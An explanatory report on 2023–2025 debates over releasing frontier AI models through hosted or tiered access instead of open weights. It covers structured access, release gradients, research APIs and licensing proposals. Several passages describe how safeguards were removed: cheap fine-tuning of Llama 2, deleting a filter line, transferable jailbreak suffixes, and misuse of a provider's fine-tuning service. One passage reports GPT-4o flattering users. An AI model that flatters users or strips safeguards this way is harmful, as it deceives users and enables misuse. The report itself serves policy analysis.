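# Proposals to require hosted or tiered access to the most capable AI models, 2023–2025

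## What is structured access, and what would it mean to make it the default?

Structured access is a way of releasing an AI model in which the developer keeps the model and gives other people controlled use of it, usually over the internet. The alternative is to publish the model's files so that anyone can download them. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers, think tanks, companies and legislators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union debated whether the most capable models should be released only through structured access, and whether the law should require it. The debate concerned foundation models, which developers train on broad data and other people can adapt to many tasks, and especially frontier models, the foundation models at or near the highest capability of their time (legal definitions vary).

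### What a downloaded model lets a person do

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does better on its examples, so they hold what the model has learned, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but copying its weights is cheap. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

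An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but most come without their training data or training code, and some carry licence terms. The weights matter most for safety because a competent programmer who has them and knows the model's architecture can write the code needed to run it.

Someone who has a model's weights can do things that a customer of a hosted model cannot do, or can do only as far as the provider permits. They can run the model privately, on their own machines (which must be powerful for the largest models) or on rented servers. A hospital or bank then need not send its records to the developer, and the developer doesn't see what it does with the model. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour, for instance to handle a minority language or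 draft legal documents. Some providers sell fine-tuning of hosted models too, but they can inspect the training data and refuse the job.

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are in the code that runs the model. Seger and colleagues report that a user could disable the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting a single line. Other safeguards come from training the model to refuse certain requests, which further training can undo. Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large chat model from Meta, for under $200 of compute, according to the literature review in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The same review notes that Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from a closed model through its provider's own fine-tuning service. Hosting therefore doesn't guarantee that safeguards will hold,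 but it lets the provider fix such a vulnerability once it is discovered.

People who download a model can also keep using it for as long as they want. Providers of closed models regularly retire old versions, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that this has already made it harder for scientists to reproduce each other's results.

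### Shevlane's definition

The book chapter *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) introduced the term for a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. The controls are meant to stop the user from doing harm with the system, deliberately or not, and from getting around the limits by modifying or rebuilding the system.

Structured access uses two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system, for what purposes, and how much. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedures around it. For example, to prevent its language model from being used for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who want it for that purpose. Modification and reproduction controls keep people from bypassing the use controls by altering or copying the model. The developer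 withholds the weights and training code, guards its servers against theft, and may cap the number of queries so that nobody can train a copy on the model's answers.

Structured access is based on a distinction between software as information and software as a tool. A file of model weights is both. Earlier debates about publication were mostly about which information to share. Shevlane thought this question had no good answer for software with both good and bad uses, since anyone who knows enough to run it for the good ones knows enough for the bad ones. He cites DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. Its developers published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to generate text, so people couldn't use the chatbot at all unless they found a substitute online, which gave them the complete system. Structured access avoids this problem by letting people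 use the tool while the developer keeps the information.

Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the provider's servers. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), those it forbade (spam) and those it judged case by case (social media posts), and it could block customers who broke the rules. Its predecessor, GPT-2, does not count as structured access under Shevlane's definition. OpenAI cautiously released the smaller versions first, but it could not control what people did with any version once it was out.

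Structured access can in principle cover software that runs on the user's own machine, if the software is encrypted or the model's weights stop working when altered. Shevlane thought this would be hard to achieve and treated hosted access as the standard case. It was also the standard case in nearly all the later policy debate.

### From fully closed to fully open

Developers can release AI models to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts models from 2018 to 2022 into six levels by how their developers first released them.

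| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, apart perhaps from an announcement | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | More access step by step, while the developer studies misuse | GPT-2 (OpenAI), four sizes over nine months in 2019 |
| Hosted | A chat window, app or web page | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Requests from the user's own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
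| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

The scale has held up reasonably well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar one, placing Anthropic's Claude 4 at the API level, OpenAI's GPT-5 at API access with fine-tuning, and Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 among the downloadable models. That version leaves out staged release, which makes sense because staged release describes how access changes over time and can end anywhere on the scale. Policy writers tend to use "hosted access" for both the app and the API, since the model stays on the provider's servers in both cases.

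Who gets access is separate from how deep the access goes. A developer can limit either an API or a download to approved users. Under tiered access, the depth varies by user. The public might get a chat window, vetted researchers might see the model's internals, and auditors might see everything. Shevlane had already suggested this, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposed it again in October 2026.

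Access restrictions work much better on hosted models than on downloadable ones. Stability AI planned to release Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with hosted access, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in early 2023, and it leaked within about a week. The important dividing line on Solaiman's scale is therefore between API access and downloads, because a developer can still reverse its decision until the model can be downloaded.

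### Five strengths of "default"

A call to make structured access the default can mean anything from a recommendation to a ban. It helps to separate five strengths, each with an example of a rule:

1. Advice to developers: "Developers should consider hosted access before they publish the weights of a highly capable model."
2. A duty to assess: "A developer must test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release, and then decides for itself whether to publish the weights."
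3. A presumption of hosted access: "The weights of a frontier model stay unpublished unless the developer shows that publication is safe enough."
4. A licensing regime: "Nobody may train or release a frontier model without prior permission from a government agency."
5. Prohibition: "Nobody may publish the weights of a model above a set level of capability."

Advice is voluntary, while the other four are mandates, meaning binding legal requirements. The biggest jump among the mandates is probably from a duty to assess to a presumption of hosted access. Suppose a developer tests its model thoroughly and the results are inconclusive. Under a duty to assess, the developer has met its legal obligation and may publish the model. Under a presumption of hosted access, it may not, because the burden of proof has shifted to the developer. Since the risks of the technology are hard to measure, the burden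 of proof may settle most cases. A licensing regime also moves the decision from the developer to an official, who must approve the release in advance. Under a prohibition, nobody can approve it.

Every mandate must define which models it covers. A compute threshold covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) cites thresholds of 10^25 FLOP for the EU's AI Act and 10^26 for the US executive order of October 2023. A capability threshold covers models that tests show to have a specified ability, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon.

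A rule against publishing weights is also only part of structured access, because a company could obey it by giving outsiders no access at all, as DeepMind did with Gopher. Shevlane wanted outsiders to have some access. He suggested that governments might set standards for which capabilities developers should make available and to whom, and might require a minimum of access for outside researchers.

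### Publication is final, and hosting leaves a company in charge

The dispute turns on two facts, and serious people on both sides accept both of them.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. It cannot roll back the copies people have downloaded, whatever problems anyone finds. At the time of the paper, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Hugging Face can remove a model from its site, which deters casual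 misusers, but copies also spread by other routes. Mistral AI, for example, released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party can control it.

Kapoor and colleagues think the benefits of open models are large, but they also say plainly that releasing them is irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the same premise.

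A developer that hosts a model today can still publish the weights next year, but it cannot undo publication. For this reason, Seger and colleagues recommended holding back some future models "at least initially".

How much this asymmetry should count depends on two things. One is marginal risk, the risk that publication adds to what closed models and existing tools such as web search already make possible. If a model adds almost nothing, it hardly matters that nobody can recall it, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small additions can accumulate over many releases. The other is how soon somebody else publishes an equally capable model. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier,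 analysis finds* (2026). With a gap that size, one company that keeps its weights private delays the open release of similar capabilities by some months. The delay is temporary, but it may help a lot if defenders use it to fix their software.

Hosting also leaves control with a company. Kapoor and colleagues object that developers of closed models decide unilaterally what counts as acceptable behaviour for systems that more and more people rely on for information. Solaiman adds that these companies are mostly in Western countries, while people all over the world use their products. The company can also change the rules whenever it likes. According to Shevlane's 2022 chapter, OpenAI was keen to keep outside developers from building an open-ended chatbot on GPT-3. OpenAI launched its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT, in November of that year.

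Shevlane called the centralisation of power an obvious criticism of structured access and gave two replies. First, he argued that a freely downloadable model lets each user do as they like with it but gives them no say over what anyone else does. Real power-sharing would need a collective body to set the terms of access, and publishing the model undermines any such body. Second, he doubted that the weak gain most from free access to AI. An employee cannot use an AI surveillance system on their boss, just as making handcuffs widely available does not give everyone the power of arrest.

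The point about freedom and power seems right, but it holds only if the collective body exists. In 2022, Shevlane raised the possibility that governments could set the standards, or that an expert body could supervise a shared repository hosting many developers' models. Without such an institution, a mandate for hosted access would leave the decisions to the companies that already own the models, which is what the critics feared.

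### 2023–2025 in outline

Solaiman published the gradient in February 2023, shortly before the LLaMA leak, and Seger and colleagues' report for the Centre for the Governance of AI followed in September. On 30 October President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which also commissioned a government report on models with widely available weights. By February 2024 EU negotiators had agreed on an AI Act that partly exempts open models, and the UK's AI Safety Institute had named widely available weights as a priority. That month NTIA (2024) asked the public for comments. It received 332, and in July it concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, and Biden left office. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists his order as defunct (*Executive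 Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

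## What did governance researchers recommend about open-sourcing the most capable models?

In September 2023, Seger and colleagues made the most detailed early case for withholding model weights. Their report has more than twenty authors, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, and states that not every author endorses every claim. They use "open-sourcing" to mean making a model's architecture and weights freely available to the public, so their argument applies to open-weight models in general.

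The researchers argue that future models may be able to cause extreme harm, that publishing the weights of such models would probably help attackers more than defenders, and that other methods can provide much of what people value in openness. Their case depends heavily on the last claim. If hosted access gave people everything a download does, even a small risk would justify keeping the weights private. The less hosted access gives them, the larger the risk has to be to justify withholding the weights.

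### Which models the argument covers

Seger and colleagues define highly capable foundation models as those that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. They avoid the term "frontier model" because a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after newer models have moved the frontier past it. They define extreme harm as significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, and cite earlier work that puts the scale at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

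The definition includes no test score or compute threshold, so a regulator couldn't apply it as it stands. It also describes general ability, while the worry is about particular dangerous abilities, and a model can have one without the other. The report notes that researchers have used narrow AI tools from the drug industry to design chemical weapons. Such tools fall outside the definition, though the report calls for similar care with them.

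The report's main text calls it "prudent to assume" that the next generation of models could be capable enough to pose some extreme risks. In a footnote to the first recommendation, though, the report says it does not claim that existing models are too risky and makes no prediction about the next generation. These statements don't quite contradict each other, since people can prepare for a danger without forecasting it. But such precaution supports testing the next models thoroughly and doesn't by itself justify withholding them.

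### Why publication may help attackers more than defenders

Publishing the code of ordinary software usually helps defence. Attackers could probably have found the vulnerabilities anyway, and publication lets many more people look for them. A patch usually fixes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Seger and colleagues take this analysis from a 2020 paper by Shevlane and Dafoe and give four reasons to expect a different result for highly capable AI models.

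One risk of open-sourcing a model is that attackers can remove its safeguards and train it to do new dangerous things. The further training is harder than removing safeguards because it takes a suitable dataset, some computing power and expertise, but it costs far less than building a model. The report estimates that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on training the largest version of Llama 2. Renting the hardware to run that model cost about $4 an hour.

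Attackers can also use published weights to find weaknesses that they would have struggled to find otherwise. In July 2023 Zou and colleagues used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. The strings also worked on the hosted models GPT-4, Bard and Claude, so publishing one model can weaken the safeguards of others. But openness also had a benefit here, because experimenting on open models let researchers discover a flaw in hosted ones.

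Flaws in a model are also hard to repair. Developers understand little of how their models work internally, so they may not be able to trace a failure to its source. Outputs vary between runs, which makes it difficult to rule out every bad answer. Some kinds of misuse require changes in society, which patching the model can't bring about.

Finally, fixes often don't reach the people who run the model. Many users of open-source software fail to install updates, even when the licence requires it. Users of an AI model may have a reason to refuse updates, because a safety update often removes something the old version could do. The report's example is someone who makes nude art with an image generator and would rather keep the version that allows it.

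The points about removing safeguards and distributing repairs seem the most durable, since they follow from users having their own copies of the model. The difficulty of finding and repairing flaws depends more on the state of the science, which could improve. Seger and colleagues call their overall conclusion tentative because the balance will vary with the model, its use and the components released, and because better defences may arrive. They argue where the balance probably lies but do not measure how much attackers gain in practice.

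### Outside evaluation without the weights

The first benefit of openness the report examines is that outsiders can check a model for faults. Hosted access can allow much of the same checking. A developer can pay members of the public to report problems, as software companies do. OpenAI tried this early on with ChatGPT, offering $20,000 in API prizes, and received more than 1,500 submissions, though they seemed to add little to what its own testers had found. A developer can also invite specialists. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before its release, largely by sending it prompts and studying the answers.

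Staged release through an API can give a developer evidence about whether to publish the model. If the developer has to add many safety measures between stages, publication would probably lead to misuse, because people who download the model can remove those measures. Staged release causes delay, and competitors may win customers in the meantime unless regulation requires the whole industry to follow the same process.

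Some evaluations need more access than an API normally allows. Certain behaviours appear only after further training, so evaluators must be able to fine-tune the model, but a provider may limit the data they can use or how much training they can do. Outside developers can also fix a simple bug in an open model and send back the fix, while customers of a hosted model can only report it.

How much access outside researchers need was the subject of a companion study, Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, published that October. Bucknall was also one of the authors of the September report. The study distinguishes five kinds of access:

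- sampling, which means sending prompts and receiving outputs, perhaps along with the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word;
- fine-tuning;
- inspecting the model's internals, such as its weights and the calculations it performs on a given input;
- modifying those internals, for instance by switching off one part to see how the behaviour changes;
- information about the model, such as its training data, its architecture and related versions of different sizes.

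Bucknall and Trager then examined 66 papers on AI safety and recorded how their authors had reached the models they studied.

| Research area | Internal access at the developer | API | Open-source model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models do what users want) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation (measuring capabilities and safety) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work inside) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
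| Robustness (coping with attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Evaluation researchers could work through an API, but none of the 19 alignment papers or 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Of the 18 papers by academics, ten used open-source models and five used APIs. The sample leans towards company research because the search began with publications by five AI organisations and then followed citations to them. The sample also reflects what APIs allowed up to April 2023, which is less than a hosted service could allow in principle.

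### Faster progress, and what an API would need to offer

The second benefit is faster progress. Seger and colleagues divide progress by type and find that openness helps most with new applications, since many people can adapt a model and test it thoroughly inside their own products. As substitutes, they propose plugins, which the developer or an auditor reviews before they connect a hosted model to other services, and gated downloads, in which the developer gives the weights only to people it has vetted. They suggest keeping records of the recipients and marking each copy so that a leak can be traced. These methods preserve some outside invention, but each new idea needs approval. People who tinker without a clear plan, or who have no institution behind them, would probably lose the most.

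The report argues that openness does less for progress at the frontier, because few organisations outside the leading companies have the computing power, data and staff to contribute. It also doubts that faster progress there is a benefit unless it increases the good uses of AI more than the dangers.

Bucknall and Trager's interviews with 12 researchers complicate the case both for and against open-sourcing models for safety research. Seven, all at universities, reported that access often decided which projects they pursued. But publishing the weights would not have helped all of them. One researcher who needed to fine-tune a model found the largest open ones too expensive and complicated to work with. A good hosted service, running on the provider's hardware, could be more useful to such researchers than downloadable weights.

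The open models of 2023 were often too weak to show abilities that appear only in the largest models, so researchers studying those abilities had to use hosted models, which they knew too little about. In one published case, an author attributed a model's behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback. After publication, several sources told the author that the model had never been trained this way, which invalidated the explanation.

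Interpretability research was the hardest kind to support through hosted access. One interviewee thought researchers would need "everything", including full access to the model's code, at least for now. Another thought some experiments could work without revealing the exact numbers inside the model. Limited access mattered less in 2023 because interpretability methods were too immature for the largest models and most researchers used small ones. Bucknall and Trager expected access to become more important if the methods matured.

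They proposed a "research API", a service with features that ordinary customers did not get. Researchers could see which model they were using, how the developer had trained it, and the probabilities behind each output. They could also adjust how the model selects words, fine-tune it, and compare families of related models. Old versions would stay available so that others could repeat an experiment. Researchers who were more trusted would get deeper access, and each project would get the minimum it needed.

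Even a research API carries some risk. Bucknall and Trager note that revealing a model's size can give competitors a target, and that people can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The research API is still the most convincing substitute for openness in this literature, because it is based on what researchers do. But companies had yet to build such a service, so the proposal could show only that hosted access might replace openness for much safety research.

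### Distributed control is the hardest benefit to replace

The third benefit is that open models take some power away from the leading companies. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, made this argument for releasing Stable Diffusion, saying he trusted the community more than a "centralized, unelected entity". Seger and colleagues reply that "democratising AI" can mean at least four things, and that open weights help with some of these more than others.

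Open weights help most with AI development, because they let more people examine and change models. They also help with use, since developers can adapt a model to neglected needs, although people can benefit from a system they don't operate themselves. For example, a laboratory could keep a drug-discovery model under tight control and make the resulting medicines widely available. Open weights spread profits to some extent, because users pay the developer less and rivals can build competing products. They help least with governance, meaning decisions about which systems to build and what rules to apply.

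The report adds that publishing a model can strengthen the company that made it. Outsiders improve the model for free, the company uses their improvements in its own products, and it can recruit from a community that already knows its tools. This is a fair argument against assuming that downloadable models solve the problem of concentrated power, but a weaker one for hosted access, under which the company keeps the model and the revenue and makes the final decisions.

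The substitutes proposed for this benefit include citizens' assemblies on AI policy, oversight boards with members chosen by lot from the public, and a "golden share" that could outvote all other shareholders and would be held in trust for a public purpose, none of which is a form of access to models. The proposals for sharing profits are taxation and promises by companies to give away very large windfalls. Any of these might distribute power more effectively than open weights do. But a company can switch its model to hosted access in a day, while such institutions take years to build and need the consent of the people who would lose power. Until they exist, the public would have one less check on the companies.

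Downloading a model also lets people use it privately and keep it after its provider retires it, two benefits that fall outside the report's three headings. The claim that other methods can replace openness seems strong for testing a model's behaviour, plausible for much other safety research if companies build the right tools, and weak for independence from the company.

### The five recommendations

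Seger and colleagues end with five recommendations, which fall at different points on the scale from advice to prohibition.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Accept that publishing certain highly capable models would be too dangerous, at least for a time | Developers and governments | Advice that depends on a finding of risk |
| Base decisions to open-source on rigorous risk assessments | Developers | Advice, or a duty to assess if governments require it |
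| Consider less risky alternatives to open-sourcing | Developers | Advice |
| Define detailed standards for releasing each component of a model | Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities | Advice, and possibly a step towards regulation |
| Oversee open-source models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough | Governments | Mandates, which could range from a duty to assess to licensing |

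Under its first recommendation, the paper says developers should consider a default policy of releasing a model by means other than open-sourcing if they find that it poses significant threats and that the benefits of open-sourcing do not outweigh them. This is much weaker than a presumption of hosted access, because the default takes effect only once the developer has found a serious threat. The paper also leaves room to open-source such a model later, when society has better defences.

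Under the recommendation on risk assessment, assessors should go beyond standard safety tests and estimate how easily someone could remove the safeguards and spread an uncensored version. Testers should be able to fine-tune the model before release, since attackers will be able to do so afterwards. If the safeguards are too easy to remove, the developer may do better to avoid creating the dangerous ability. Stability AI did this with later versions of Stable Diffusion by removing inappropriate images from the training data.

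The fifth recommendation is the only one that calls for compulsion. The paper expresses doubt that companies will voluntarily assess risks properly or choose assessors who might embarrass them. It compares liability with regulation. Liability makes developers pay for harm that they could have foreseen or avoided. It is flexible, but it cannot stop a release in advance, and courts may struggle to trace harm to the developer when a criminal has misused the model. Regulation can stop a release in advance, but it raises compliance costs and risks industry capture of the regulator. It might require assessments, set conditions for open-sourcing, or even require a licence.

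The report doesn't recommend a particular mix of these options because the right one depends heavily on context. It also warns that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage, and sums up its approach as "make open-source decisions with care". The report fairly directly supports a duty to assess, but treats anything stronger as a possibility for governments to study, so citing it in support of a ban on open weights overstates its position.

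### From advice to written procedures

The report named Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, as one body that could write the missing standards. Within weeks, on 24 October 2023, the organisation launched its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) in London, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit, and invited public comments until 15 January 2024. In its announcement, Partnership on AI (2023) credited experts from Meta and Microsoft, among others, with helping to develop the guidance. Meta's involvement is notable because the company had published the weights of Llama 2 that July, but it doesn't commit Meta to following the advice.

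A developer selects a type of model and a type of release, and the guidance gives a matching set of recommendations. When a blogger, Boucher, selected a frontier model with open access, the guidance recommended leaning at first towards staged rollouts and restricted access, and considering open availability after gaining confidence in how to manage the risks. Boucher read this as a polite way of saying "don't do that".

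This goes a little further than the September report, because the caution applies to frontier models as a class, before anyone has found a specific threat. It amounts to a voluntary presumption of restricted access. A year later, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) came with checklists for frontier models in closed development, frontier models with restricted access, and open release of general-purpose models, but none for the open release of a frontier model.

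In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) proposed that companies add a "Responsible Access Policy" to their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them. Several companies had already published such frameworks. OpenAI's mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for trust. The proposed policy would have at least three elements: tests of what a model can do under each form of access, an assessment of each group of users, and advance commitments about when the company will grant or withdraw access.

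They suggest recording the results in a grid. The rows are groups of users: governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. The columns are types of access: a chat window, an API, an API with fine-tuning, and a download of the weights. For each combination, the company states whether the evidence shows that access would be safe and beneficial, more research is needed, or the risks might outweigh the benefits. The grid can show that a model is safe for the public in a chat window but unsafe as a download.

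One suggested commitment is never to offer a form of access without a clear safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that the access is safe enough. A company that adopted this would take on the burden of proof, but it could later drop the commitment. Kembery and Reed also warn that a policy that exists mainly on paper could reduce support for legislation without improving access decisions. They add that excessive caution could delay safety research and useful applications, and concentrate power over AI.

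By 2025 some proposals more openly placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to release a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed opening a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be controlled. Most models would probably still qualify for open release. A model above a set safety threshold, but with clear scientific value, would go only to vetted researchers, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank admit approved scientists. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they could work with the model but not copy its weights. A model that no tier could make safe would not be released.

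Unlike Seger and colleagues, who in 2023 would have held a model back after it was found to be dangerous, Özcan and colleagues would hold it back until it was found to be safe. Their proposal has two practical weaknesses. It leaves government safety institutes and other experts to work out the thresholds, and its middle tier depends on downloads that can leak, as Meta's first LLaMA model did.

It also works only if the main developers adopt it, and the paper gives an example of what happens when they don't. In 2025, Anthropic judged that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, DeepSeek's updated R1, which has open weights, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general benchmark index. This shows how little one company's caution restrains the others, though the paper acknowledges that the index doesn't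 measure the same thing as Anthropic's risk tests, so the scores don't establish that R1 was equally dangerous.

### Who decides which researchers get in

Researchers who rely on a company for access depend on its goodwill. The company can favour applicants who are likely to help its business, and withdraw access from those who embarrass it. Seger and colleagues take this objection seriously and describe a subtler version, "independence by permissions", in which outside academics may do careful and honest work, but the company decides what they can study by choosing which permissions to grant. The academics may not know what to ask for, since the company knows far more about the model than they do.

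The paper proposes that an independent body with members from several sectors, rather than the company, decide who gets access and how deep that access goes. It suggests that the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce could play this role. For large and potentially dangerous models, it recommends that governments consider mandatory audits, so that a developer can't pick a friendly auditor. Auditors would publish their reports or share them with a government overseer, and the developer would have to respond.

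Bucknall and Trager offer two options. The milder one is a board that belongs to the company but is independent of its research, and the stronger one is a trusted outside organisation that stands between developers and researchers. They caution that an outside organisation could breach competition law, make it too hard for newcomers to enter AI research, or concentrate more power in the leading companies.

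These proposals deal better with favouritism than with revocation. A fair gatekeeper can choose among applicants, but it cannot make a company keep an old model running without the legal power to do so. A researcher with a downloaded copy doesn't have this problem because nobody can take the copy back, but nobody can take one back from a criminal either. Only the proposals backed by law, such as mandatory audits or a government committee on research access, would bind an unwilling company. Confidentiality would still be a difficulty. Bucknall and Trager would share the most sensitive details only with researchers who promise not to pass them on, and they acknowledge that this could limit what those researchers can publish.

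## How would licensing frontier models have affected the release of weights?

Seger and colleagues listed licensing among the options for governments in September 2023, but by then company executives and US senators had been discussing it publicly for four months. Most of their proposals contained little about open weights. But several included conditions that a company can meet only while it controls every copy of the model, which could have prevented the release of weights without explicitly banning it.

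### Altman's testimony and Microsoft's blueprint

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He suggested that the US government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing. He also proposed a US or global agency, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). The law firm Pillsbury names four senators from both parties who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had an obligation to act on AI before the risks became real.

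Altman's opening statement did not define the threshold or distinguish between offering a model through an API and publishing its weights. Both are forms of release, so a developer of open-weight models above the threshold would presumably have needed a licence too. OpenAI later changed its position on licensing.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Companies using AI for high-risk purposes would have to assess its effects, for instance by testing it for bias, but nobody would need permission to publish a model. This approach would restrict the release of weights much less than licensing would. Its weakness is that criminals could download a model and ignore the requirements.

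Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft endorsed Altman's call and added detail. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposed requiring companies to get a licence from a new regulator before developing or deploying a "highly capable" foundation model. The regulator could start with a compute threshold and replace it with a capability threshold once researchers knew how to set one. Licensed developers would give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, have internal and outside experts test the model before release, and monitor it afterwards.

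Microsoft also wanted to license the data centres in which companies test and deploy these models. Operators would protect the models from attack and, for sensitive uses, check customers' identities, much as banks do. A developer could qualify with its own data centre instead of using a big cloud provider's.

Microsoft's chapter on licensing does not discuss open release. A later passage on transparency notes that many experts think model weights must be kept secret, and it describes the ease of moving weights across borders as a problem. Microsoft's proposed rule on data centres would probably have been enough to stop public downloads, because people who download a model can run it anywhere. A developer might still have been able to share its weights with other licensed operators.

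### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

In a letter dated 6 June 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the leak of LLaMA, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers (Office of Senator Hawley, 2023). They put "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta should have known the model would spread.

The senators acknowledged that outside experts can find and fix vulnerabilities in open models, that some research is harder to do on closed ones, and that centralising AI could entrench the big technology companies. But they concluded that, at that stage of the technology, developers could update models and respond to abuse more effectively if the models were centralised.

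Their evidence for this was mixed. In their main example, ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be someone's son asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. This shows that Meta had released a model with weak safeguards, but Meta could have offered the same model through an API, or trained it to refuse before releasing it. The letter also lists malware, phishing and fraud produced with the closed ChatGPT. The stronger argument is that OpenAI could respond to those cases, while Meta could not respond to misuse of LLaMA because copies would always be available to bad actors.

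The June 2023 letter asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them, whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own servers, and when it considered full access necessary. It also asked whether Meta had a policy for withholding models above a certain size or capability. An official would need to ask the same questions before licensing an open release, but the letter did not propose a licence, and Meta could answer as it liked. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023.

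### A licence for the highest-risk models

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, gave the most careful account of licensing. The paper has 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and states that not every author endorses every claim. It considers requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one. To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that the model met a set of safety standards, much as in drug approval. The argument for a development licence is that someone can steal a model, or a company can use it internally, before any public release. The paper does not choose an agency to issue the licences.

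"Frontier AI Regulation", a paper published in July 2023, argued that licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities, where there is evidence of a risk of large-scale harm and milder regulation seems inadequate. It cautioned that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could be excessive. Two months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley went further, naming GPT-4 as an example of a model that should need a licence.

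Unlike Altman and Microsoft, Anderljung and colleagues discussed open weights directly. They called open-sourcing an important public good because it makes AI cheaper and lets academics study larger models. But they thought it might be prudent not to open-source potentially dangerous capabilities until safe deployment is "demonstrably feasible", just as researchers often keep newly discovered security flaws secret until the affected company has a fix. If a regulator adopted that standard, hosted access would in effect be the default for these models until the developer demonstrated safety.

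An appendix suggests that governments could also set minimal requirements for open-sourcing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute at which regulation starts. If regulation started at 10^26 FLOP, these requirements would cover models trained with 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP. The concern is that a developer could publish a model just below the regulatory threshold, and somebody else could train it further until it passed the threshold. A hosted model trained with the same amount of compute would not face these requirements.

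At least one supporter of licensing wanted it partly to limit open release. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, head of the US research organisation RAND, who called for regulation under which tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world". The consultancy Gladstone AI proposed restrictions of this kind in a 2024 plan.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

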